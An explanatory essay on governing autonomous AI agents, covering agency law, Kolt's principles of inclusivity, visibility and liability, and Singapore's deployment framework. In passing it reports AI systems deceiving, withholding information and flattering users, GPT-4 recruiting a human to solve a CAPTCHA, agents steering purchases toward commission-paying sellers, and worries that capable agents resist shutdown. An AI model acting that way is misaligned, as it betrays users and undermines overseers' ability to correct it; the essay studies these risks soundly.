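# Governance principles for autonomous AI agents: delegation, accountability and legal objections

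## What AI agents do, and what the law means by an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions toward a goal, using tools, with limited human supervision. People and companies use AI agents to buy things, book travel, write code and publish material. An AI agent can also pass part of its task to another. Governance principles for AI agents are proposals on how much such software may do on someone's behalf and who is accountable when it causes harm. Law professors, the government of Singapore, British regulators and a US senator have put forward such principles.

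Some of the disagreement comes from the word "agent". Programmers use it for a program that acts with some independence, while lawyers use it for a person who acts on behalf of someone else. Judges have spent centuries working out what such a person may do and who is liable for their mistakes. Many scholars think software agents are similar enough for these rules to apply to them, while others think those scholars have mistaken a shared word for a real similarity.

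Even people who write only about the software disagree on what "agent" means. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed articles and compares the confusion to the long dispute over the meaning of "privacy". It quotes Singapore's framework, which acknowledges that there is no consensus and instead lists common features: planning and acting with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that the user sets.

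### From a goal to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. It can write an itinerary, but a person has to book the flights. Developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with other software, which they call scaffolding. The law professor Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), sorts the scaffolding into planning, memory and tool use. For planning, the model breaks a large task into smaller ones, often by writing out its reasoning step by step. Memory is external storage that the software searches for information the current step needs. Tools connect the agent to other programs, so it can query a search engine, open a company's files or submit payment details. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a loop in which an action changes something in the world, the software takes in the result, and the result feeds into the next action.

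OpenAI's "dots", which the company launched in September 2026, are a current example. Each dot has its own cloud computer and web browser, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user's goal can be as general as saving money. The software plans the steps and carries them out with its tools, pausing once for the user's approval.

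For now, agents must check with the user more often when they spend money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that keeps the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. So far, only US subscribers to one of the more expensive plans can use the service. Steele adds that the aim is to give the agents more control over time, and the payment company Visa has been working with OpenAI toward the same goal. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan in which users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent may pay and choose when it must ask for approval, so that agents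 could eventually complete purchases without a manual checkout each time.

AutoGPT, an early and unreliable agent from 2023, also at first asked for the user's consent before certain actions. Kolt notes that its developers meant to relax this requirement as the project progressed. When developers do this, users give instructions in advance instead of deciding on each purchase. Those instructions do not cover every situation, and agency law consists largely of rules for the situations they leave out.

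### Principal, agent and third party

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the audience at his presentation of dots that they could delegate work to one as they would to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A chief of staff is an agent in the legal sense. The standard American account of agency is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Under its definition, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

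The third party is whoever the agent deals with. If a shop's buyer orders stock from a supplier in the shop's name, the contract is between the shop and the supplier, and the buyer ordinarily owes the supplier nothing. Agents are useful because they can bind the people who appoint them, and dangerous to those people for the same reason. Whether an agent's act is binding depends on the agent's authority, which is what the agent has permission to do, as distinct from what it is able to do.

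Actual authority comes from the principal's words and conduct toward the agent. Some of it is express, and the rest is implied because nobody can spell out every detail. Implied authority covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail so that it arrives by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. The agent finds one carrier at $95 and another at $75, has doubts about the cheaper one, and pays $95. That choice is probably within the agent's authority, although the principal never mentioned carriers. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50 personally. When an instruction is unclear, the agent must interpret it as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask.

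Apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes. Suppose a shop owner gives an employee the title of purchasing manager but privately forbids any order above $2,000. A supplier unaware of the limit accepts an order for $5,000. The employee had no actual authority to place it, but the contract still binds the owner, because the owner's conduct gave the supplier good reason to believe that the employee did. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, because the third party's belief has to trace back to the principal.

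If the agent had neither kind of authority, the principal can refuse the deal or ratify it, which means accepting it after the fact. If the principal refuses, the third party can usually claim against the agent for implicitly promising authority it did not have. These rules assume that the agent has assets of its own and could lose them.

### Loyalty and subagents

An agent who stays within the limits of an instruction can still cheat the person who gave it. Agency law therefore adds a duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. Without the principal's consent, the agent may not take a personal profit from the principal's transactions, act for the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who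 has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full amount and keeps the difference. The agent broke the duty even though the principal got the widgets within budget. A related duty requires the agent to pass on facts the principal would want to know.

The duty of loyalty spares the principal from having to forbid every possible abuse in advance. For AI agents, it raises concerns about the company behind the software. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The purchase satisfies the instruction, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach this duty.

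A subagent is an agent whom another agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. The old general rule is that an agent may not appoint one, because the principal chose that particular agent. Kolt takes two exceptions from the *Restatement*. An agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. An agent may also do so in an emergency, when the principal can't be reached and someone has to protect the principal's interests. In either case, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. In practice it can be hard to tell whether a person who helps with a transaction is a subagent, a second agent of the same principal, or an independent business selling a service, and the duties differ accordingly.

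Economists study a wider version of this relationship, which they call the principal-agent problem. Anyone who delegates relies on somebody with different interests and better information. An employer cannot fully judge a candidate's skill before hiring, or the quality of the work afterwards, and closer monitoring costs money, which reduces the gain from delegating. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. Users of AI agents face the same information gap. They often cannot tell beforehand whether a general assistant can handle a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well. It is harder to say where the difference in interests lies. Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest as limited but growing. However, their developers are companies with revenue to earn, and software that works toward a measurable goal, such as profit, may reach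 it at the expense of things the user cared about but never mentioned.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

Agency law determines who is party to a contract and what an agent and a principal owe each other. For other harm, lawyers mainly use three kinds of liability.

Vicarious liability makes a person legally responsible, even without fault, for a wrong committed by someone acting for them. The usual case is an employer whose employee injures someone while doing their job. A business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. The doctrine applies only if whoever acted could commit a legal wrong, which a program currently cannot.

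Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that the failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A developer who skips obvious tests might be negligent, and so might a user who gives an untried agent an unlimited credit card.

Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product that causes harm. In American law, the defect may be in the manufacture, design or warnings, and a person injured by a manufacturing defect does not have to prove carelessness. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and how far they apply to software is still disputed.

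American and English courts are also generally reluctant to award damages in negligence or product liability for purely financial losses, which they leave to contract law. A user whose AI shopping agent wastes money but damages nothing may therefore have to rely on terms of service that the developer wrote.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harm, and that AI agents strain tort law because they produce results nobody programmed or anticipated. The article overstates the role of intent, since negligence does not require it. But unanticipated results do pose a problem, because it is hard to show that someone should have guarded against an outcome no one expected.

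Blame is harder still to assign when several parties contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. When many people have a part in an outcome, each part can look too small or too innocent to justify blame. With AI agents, the main parties are the developer, who builds the model or the agent; the deployer, who puts it into service; and the user, who gives it a task. One company may be more than one of these. The user words the request but cannot see how the software will carry it out. The deployer typically chooses which accounts and tools the agent can reach, and the developer shapes its general behaviour without knowing what any particular user will ask for. A developer can also bias the result, as in The Regulatory Review's example of a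 shopping agent configured to favour retailers who share their revenue with the developer, through instructions that the user never sees. The law of principal and agent has no obvious place for this kind of influence, an objection that the legal scholar Christina Lee has developed at length.

### Can software be an agent in law?

An AI agent is not an agent under the *Restatement*, which requires both principal and agent to be persons, meaning human beings, organisations, governments or other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. A comment in the text describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On this view, an AI agent that orders groceries is the user's tool, much as a web browser is, and the order is the user's own.

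Kolt calls this the apparent consensus, but has two reservations. The comment describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology changes. The *Restatement* also cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Even so, nobody can safely assume today that a court would treat an AI agent as its user's legal agent. The current disagreement is over whether designers and courts should apply agency law's rules by analogy to software that falls outside them, as Kolt does in arguing for principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability, and whether legislators should change the rules.

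Scholars were arguing about this long before the software could do much. Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights. Online trade soon raised the more practical question of whether a contract exists when a computer places or accepts an order without any human knowing. In 1997, John Fischer argued that the law should treat a computer as an agent when a business uses it as it would use a human agent.

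The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts that "electronic agents" form without any human review. Its official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. A federal statute of 2000 also protects such contracts, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. These laws make clear that a program can form a contract by placing an order, but they do much less to protect a user whose program orders the wrong thing.

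Samir Chopra and Laurence White returned to agency law in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt considers the most comprehensive treatment. Their work supports seeing agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Others had rejected the comparison outright. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that a relationship between a person and a bot with actual authority would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. Loyalty in particular seemed irrelevant. Margaret Jane Radin observed in 2000 that people trust computers more than other people because computers do not embezzle. There is less reason for that trust when the developer takes a commission.

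### The mug order

In an invented example that combines these problems, a shop owner tells an AI agent to buy 500 mugs for at most $2,000. The shop's agent passes the order to another company's AI agent, the sourcing agent. The sourcing agent buys 5,000 mugs for $20,000 from a seller that pays a commission to the developer of the shop's agent.

The mugs cost $4 each in both the instruction and the purchase, so a check on the total would have caught the mistake, but a check on the unit price would not. The example therefore assumes that the shop's agent has standing permission to spend, which ChatGPT Wallet does not yet offer. Shopping agents do overspend, though some of the documented cases are very small. Riedl and Desai cite an agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

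Some facts are open, because the answers may turn on them. The owner may or may not have known about the commission, the seller may or may not have had reason to suspect a mistake, and the error may have arisen in either agent or in the message between them. The order raises at least these questions:

- Did the instruction to buy mugs permit the shop's agent to bring in another company's agent?
- Did the $2,000 limit bind the sourcing agent, and does it matter whether the limit ever reached it?
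- Must the owner pay the seller for 5,000 mugs?
- If so, who owes the owner the extra $18,000, and on what legal ground?
- Should someone have told the owner about the commission, even if no other seller was cheaper?
- What records would show where 500 became 5,000, and who would have to keep them?
- Would treating either program as an agent in the legal sense change any of the answers?

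## Kolt's three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, takes up many of the questions the mug order raises. He posted a first draft in April 2024, and the *Notre Dame Law Review* published the article in 2026. Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to work out what goes wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents, and why the usual remedies may not help. He leaves aside whether a court would apply agency law to software. He then proposes three principles for the companies that build agents and the officials who regulate them. Agents should serve a wider range of interests than the user's (inclusivity), people should be able to find out what agents do (visibility), and those who build, deploy and use agents should answer for the harm they cause (liability).

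### Four problems with delegating to software

Kolt's recurring example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the task in 2023 as a test of what AI could do. The user gives a target, a budget and a rough deadline, but doesn't say which website to use, what to sell, which customers to approach or how to reach them. An agent might make $1 million by selling good mugs or by selling bad ones with misleading advertisements, and the user has stated no preference between the two.

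Kolt expects AI agents to need rules for interpreting such instructions, as human agents have, because a ban on breaking the law would still leave them wide discretion. One option is to train agents to treat their understanding of the user's goal as uncertain, so that they ask more often. But answering questions takes the user's time, and an agent that asks about everything saves little work.

Ambiguous authority is harder to manage when the agent has information that the user lacks. Human agents have a duty to pass on important facts, but applying that duty to software would require establishing what the software "knows", which Kolt calls an open scientific question. Kolt also disagrees with earlier legal writers who saw no issue of honesty because they thought a program simply follows its programming. He says AI systems can already deceive people, strategically withhold information and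 flatter users.

Kolt collects several proposals for turning the legal duty of loyalty into design rules. Agents could be required to disclose facts that might create a conflict of interest and to keep the user's information confidential. They could also be presumed disloyal until they explained how their choices served the user. The shop's agent in the mug order would then have to justify buying from a seller that pays the agent's developer. Kolt does not expect this to be easy. Getting software to act in someone's interests is, on some level, what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

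Subagents make these problems worse. AutoGPT could already create other agents, and in one experiment researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. Kolt asks when an AI agent should be allowed to appoint a subagent, whether it may appoint people, and whether a subagent should report to the human principal or only to the agent that appointed it. If it reports only to the agent, the person whose money is at stake may know the least. Kolt thinks agency law's two exceptions, for consent and for emergencies, could be a starting point, but he does not work out how they would apply to software.

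### Why rewards, supervision and punishment work poorly

Employers and shareholders have long managed the people who act for them by rewarding good work, watching for bad work and punishing it. Kolt argues that each of these methods is much less effective when the agent is software.

Profit-sharing works because people want money, but "robots don't necessarily care about money", as Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write in a law review article that Kolt quotes. A developer could try to make an agent care about its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Rewards may also address the wrong fault. They can correct bad motives, such as those of a chief executive who gets rich at the shareholders' expense. But an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation usually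 lacks competence, which rewards would not fix.

Agents' speed and scale make them hard to supervise, because an agent may do more in an hour than a person can check in a week. Some of its work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is hard to judge even with plenty of time. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price consider it fundamentally circular to ask humans to check systems that exist to outperform humans. Other AI systems could monitor agents fast enough, but they can fail in the same ways. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to act on it.

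A principal can punish a human agent by dismissing them, suing them or damaging their reputation. Shutting down an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and some researchers worry that capable agents will resist. Fines and prison would not deter software that values neither money nor freedom. Teaching it to value them could backfire, because valuing its freedom would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

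Kolt's arguments are persuasive against attempts to reward or punish the software itself, but much weaker against attempts to reward or punish the companies behind it, which do care about money. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. His third principle, liability, makes developers more careful only if they respond to the prospect of paying. Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), go further and warn against relying on agency law at all when the real issue is making these companies responsible.

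### Inclusivity: whose interests count

Researchers have usually described alignment as one AI system doing what one person wants. Kolt thinks this is too narrow. An agent that faithfully serves its user will also help a user who wants to commit fraud, and even an honest user's agent may harm people who had no say. Kolt gives the example of an agent running an online business that charges some customers unfairly high prices, or buys products that do terrible damage to the environment, while its user might be delighted with the results.

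In law, two or more principals can appoint the same agent, and a trustee may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. When the principals' or beneficiaries' interests conflict, one solution is to get everyone's consent. Kolt concedes that this would be impractical for a popular AI agent, which may have millions of principals. Third parties harmed by a transaction fit the legal model even less well, because they never appointed the agent.

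Kolt therefore rejects "single-minded loyalty" to the user as the design goal. He wants agents to promote a more diverse set of interests and values, but does not say which ones. He asks how anyone would measure a user's interests, what an agent should do if those interests are inconsistent or change over time, and who should prevail when two users want opposite things. For instance, one company might build and run both the buyer's agent and the seller's agent in a price negotiation. He also asks whether companies that have invested heavily in their agents may expect them to serve the companies' commercial interests to some degree, and whether agents should instead advance an abstract purpose and no particular person's interests.

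Kolt says he does not try to answer these questions. That leaves a serious gap, because inclusivity conflicts with the loyalty he also wants. A shop owner can easily check whether an agent stayed under $2,000, but it is much harder to check whether the agent chose a more expensive mug to avoid a polluting factory or because the seller pays a commission. An agent allowed to weigh other people's interests can use them as an excuse for neglecting its user's. A duty of disclosure would help if it covered these trade-offs as well as commissions.

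### Visibility: identifiers, monitoring, logs and audits

In some ways AI agents are easier to observe than people. Software can keep detailed records of its own activity. Developers can read a model's written reasoning and run experiments that nobody could run on an employee. In one study that Kolt cites, researchers built deceptive AI systems to test whether safety techniques worked on them. However, a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached a decision. Outsiders also have limited information about how the leading companies design and test their agents.

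Kolt points to four measures that would help: identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, monitoring in real time, activity logs, and wider access for outside auditors to the underlying models, including their code and training data. The first three predate his article. In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, proposed seven practices for developers, deployers and users:

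- Test whether the agent is suited to the task.
- Limit what it can do, and require approval for important actions.
- Give it cautious default behaviour, such as assuming that users would prefer not to spend money.
- Show the user its reasoning and a ledger of its actions.
- Have a second AI system monitor it.
- Make its actions traceable to a person.
- Make sure that someone can always shut it down, along with any subagents it has started.

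The white paper suggested making actions traceable by giving each running copy of an agent a unique identifier, much like a business registration, with information about the person it acts for. A bank could then refuse to deal with an agent without one. Shavit and colleagues also wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. In one of their examples, which resembles the mug order, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The developer, the deployer, the user and the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues gave no rule for choosing among them and listed unanswered questions under every practice.

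A month later, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which Kolt co-authored, described the options in more detail. An identifier can show only that an AI agent took part in a transaction, or it can specify which agent. It can come with an "agent card" that lists details such as the underlying model, past incidents, the agent's permissions and the companies involved. Real-time monitoring suits clear rules, such as spending limits. A monitor might pause a large purchase until the deployer confirms that the user approved it, much as banks hold suspicious payments. Real-time monitoring does not require anyone to store the data, but activity logs do, because investigators use them to reconstruct events afterwards.

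Later in 2024, Chan, Kolt and other researchers proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that single instances of a system, such as one chat session, have IDs, just as each Boeing 747 has its own identity. They thought the case for IDs was strongest where AI systems make payments or contact people. However, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that criminals could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

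In the mug order, a monitor could have stopped a $20,000 purchase that broke a $2,000 limit. If the monitor had failed, the two companies' logs would show whether the shop's agent sent the number 500 or 5,000, provided both companies had kept them long enough. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's "no-logging" option for some cloud customers still stored logs, but only for 72 hours. Logs kept for that long would probably be gone by the time the lorry arrived and the owner learned of the mistake.

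Keeping logs for longer also creates privacy risks, because records of what an agent does for someone reveal a lot about that person, and governments or companies could abuse them. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few approved companies, those companies would also gain power over everyone who needs an agent. Because of these risks, Chan and colleagues asked for more research before these measures are adopted.

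By late 2026, the measures that a company can take alone had made the most progress. Software for building agents already logged some actions in 2024, and ChatGPT Wallet's check on every purchase is a version of the approval that OpenAI's white paper recommended. The EU's AI Act also requires record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring for certain AI systems, although its drafters did not write these rules specifically for agents.

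Measures that need many companies to agree are further behind. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described frameworks for agent identity and logging as at an early stage and said it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale. In October 2026, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) was still proposing formal definitions of an agent's identifier and identity. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify technical standards for authentication between agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a register of AI agents modelled partly on company registers, with limited liability as an incentive to sign up. Basic facts about agents are also scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, set out to answer questions as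 simple as who develops the most important ones and where people use them.

### Liability: who pays, when and by what standard

Kolt wants liability to compensate people whom AI agents harm, and to make developers, deployers and users more careful. Dividing liability among these groups is difficult, but one possible criterion is control. In agency law, whether someone is liable for another person's wrongs depends largely on how much control they had over that person. Oliver, whom Kolt quotes on this point, explains that if courts simply applied this rule to AI, the case against an operator would be weaker the more autonomous the agent was. Operators could therefore escape liability by "failing to control the AI programs they operate".

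Suppose two companies run the same purchasing agent. One has an employee review every order above $1,000, and the other reviews none. Both agents cause the same harm to an outsider. The first company exercised more control, so it looks more like an employer and is more likely to have to pay damages. Companies therefore have a reason not to review orders.

Kolt proposes instead to look at each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy the harm afterwards. A court or legislator would consider what information the party had access to, such as the results of safety tests, whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and what technical and financial means it had. The company that reviews nothing gains no advantage under this test, because it could have reviewed the orders. But if courts counted only the information a company actually possessed, a developer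 could improve its position by running no safety tests, so the test works only if courts consider what the developer could reasonably have found out.

Kolt borrows two rules from the *Restatement* to decide when liability should arise. Under the first, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's actual authority or if the principal later ratified it. Kolt thinks this rule would cover some cases in which people use AI agents. Under the second, a principal is liable for harm that results from carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. Kolt would create a similar rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, which would cover decisions a developer made long before the harmful act. However, the *Restatement* limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits such unpredictable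 software.

The standard of care comes from agency law too. An agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and special skills raise the standard. By analogy, an AI agent built for tax work should meet a higher standard on a tax return than a general assistant doing the same job. Kolt sees the appeal of this but worries that large developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid specialised agents to escape the extra liability, and leave them to companies with less money, whose agents would be less reliable and less safe.

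Kolt offers no evidence for this prediction. Doctors who practise as specialists also face a higher standard, and many still specialise because the work pays well. Large AI companies may build specialised agents for the same reason. A rule could also reduce the problem by basing the standard on the task, so that a general assistant that takes on a tax return has to do it as well as a tax agent would.

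### Who would pay for the mugs

Kolt's test points first to the developer of the shop's agent, assuming that it also runs the agent. The developer could have tested how often the agent gets quantities wrong and made it compare every total with the user's limit. It can also probably afford $18,000. This kind of mistake is familiar. Kolt quotes Margaret Jane Radin's observation from 2000 that computers cannot detect when someone typed 1000 but meant 100, though he thinks newer language models may have made this less true. If the commission grows with order size, the developer has less reason to make the agent check totals.

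The liability of the company behind the sourcing agent depends on the order its agent received. If the order was for 500 mugs with a $2,000 limit and the agent bought 5,000, the company was probably best placed to prevent the mistake. If the order said 5,000 and mentioned no limit, the company could have done little except ask for confirmation. Because the sourcing agent specialises in purchasing, it might also have to meet a higher standard than the shop's general assistant.

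The owner could have withheld the standing permission to spend, but could not have tested or redesigned either agent, and may well have the least money. The owner should therefore bear little of the loss under Kolt's test.

However, the two halves of the test can conflict. Suppose the sourcing agent made the error and the start-up behind it has almost no money. The start-up was better able to prevent the harm, but the developer of the shop's agent is better able to pay for it. Kolt does not say which should count for more. A court could make the developer pay for what was mostly the start-up's mistake, or leave the owner with a claim that the start-up cannot pay.

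The test divides liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents, so it does not decide whether the owner's contract with the seller is binding or whether the seller should have questioned the order. Kolt also intends the test as a basis for new rules. Under existing law, the owner might recover nothing in negligence because the loss is purely financial.

### Whether the principles are specific enough

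One criticism of the three principles is that they are too general to implement. Kolt partly agrees, writing in his conclusion that "Principles, however, are not enough" and calling for new technical and legal infrastructure. Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend recent scholarship, praises the article as "a must-read conversation starter", a phrase that also fairly describes its limits.

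The criticism is weakest against visibility. An engineer can build an identifier and test whether a log records every payment. Someone must still decide who may read the log and how long to keep it, but those are definite choices. The liability test is less precise. Courts are used to applying general standards such as reasonable care, so they could work with Kolt's factors. But a company could not use them to predict its share of a loss, which it would need to know to buy insurance or negotiate a contract. Inclusivity is too general to implement, because nobody can test whether an agent gave other people's interests the right weight until someone decides which interests count and how much.

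Riedl and Desai take a more practical approach. They want developers to add lessons from agency law to their existing alignment training. Engineers can start on this now, but the approach relies on companies to train their agents well without being required to.

General principles may be more useful to the people who write rules. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, names inclusivity, visibility and liability as three pillars of governance for AI agents. It also mentions proposals for a safe harbour, under which deployers who log and disclose what their agents do would face less liability. Chan and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024 for people who run their own agents. Such a rule is more specific than visibility or liability alone, because it specifies what a deployer should record and what it gains by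 doing so. The rule would need careful limits, though. Without them, the company behind the sourcing agent could owe the shop less because it kept a full record of its agent changing an order from 500 mugs to 5,000.

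## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a 53-page guide to decisions that Kolt's principles don't cover, such as what a company should do before it lets an agent spend money. IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, regulates telecoms and media in Singapore. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, described the framework as the first of its kind. IMDA released version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

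The framework is voluntary and is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build their own or use another company's. IMDA asks them to limit the risks before deployment, make people accountable, install technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

### Which tasks to give an agent, and what it may access

Under IMDA's framework, an organisation first has to decide whether a task suits an agent, based on how much damage a mistake would do and how likely one is. The damage is greater if the agent handles personal data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to undo. IMDA counts entering into a contract as hard to undo, because it creates obligations to someone else. Mistakes are more likely if the agent plans its own steps, reads untrusted websites or works with several other agents. An agent that another company runs is also riskier, because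 the organisation can see and control less of what the agent does. IMDA says ordinary software that follows fixed steps may be better for some tasks.

IMDA does not weight these factors, so two companies could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions. Dayos, a Singapore software company that IMDA uses as a case study, made its own scale for an agent that handles internal IT requests. The scale is based on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

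This kind of scoring is harder than it looks. For example, Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if an impostor requested the reset, changing the password back would not recover any data the impostor had already copied.

After choosing a task, the organisation decides what the agent can access. IMDA recommends the minimum access the task requires. It also prefers limits that other software enforces, such as blocking a tool, to limits written into the agent's instructions, which a model may not follow. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, enforces such limits on its payroll agent. Each month the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Passing such limits from one agent to the next along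 with a task is a separate technical problem.

### Who is accountable

IMDA's starting point is that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests that senior leaders should decide what agents may be used for, product teams should build, test and monitor them, and security teams should look for ways to attack them. Employees who use the agents should follow company policy and report faults.

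Most organisations also depend on outside companies that supply the model, the agent or its tools. IMDA advises organisations to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts with these suppliers, and to ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool use. If a supplier doesn't offer these, the organisation should consider another supplier or limit the agent to less sensitive work.

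This is sensible advice for a bank, which can negotiate with its suppliers. A small shop usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, and under IMDA's approach it is still accountable for the agent. Under Kolt's test, accountability would instead depend on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it.

### Keeping human approval from becoming a formality

IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. It also recommends requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

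The main threat to these checkpoints is automation bias, which MDDI defines as people's tendency to trust automation too much once it has a good record. A shop owner who has approved 200 correct orders has little reason to read the next one closely. People tend to check less carefully as agents improve. IMDA also warns of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they receive too many requests.

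IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to state the risk clearly. For high-risk actions, organisations could require reviewers to justify each approval or rejection in writing. Reviewers also need to know the subject, since someone who cannot program is unlikely to spot a flaw in an agent's code. IMDA suggests checking whether the reviews work by measuring how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take to respond. Few rejections or changes, or very quick responses, may mean that reviewers are approving everything without reading it.

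These numbers are hard to interpret because even a careful reviewer will approve almost every request from an agent that makes one mistake in 300. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a faulty request and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

Another way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files freely but by default needs permission to change them, which lasts for one session. Permission to run a particular command can be permanent, although the software asks again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. This saves the programmer time, but some of the protection depends on the software detecting suspicious commands.

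IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do. An agent's speed matters more between checkpoints, where it can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, than at a checkpoint, where it has to wait for an answer. For actions between checkpoints, IMDA relies on automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents. It also recommends refusing an action by default if the approval system fails or no reviewer is available.

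### Testing, monitoring and training

IMDA advises organisations to test the agent's whole workflow as well as its final answer. A test should show whether the agent used the right tools with the right inputs and asked for approval when it should have. Testers should repeat each test, because an agent may respond differently to the same request.

A trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies shows why the intermediate steps matter. In a significant number of cases, one agent that helped people apply for social assistance included personal details the application did not need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the form would have missed this.

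IMDA recommends that an organisation, after testing an agent, deploy it first to a small group of trained users or in low-risk systems. The organisation should keep logs that nobody can delete and set alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access. It should also review significant changes, because a new model version in one agent can affect other agents that depend on it.

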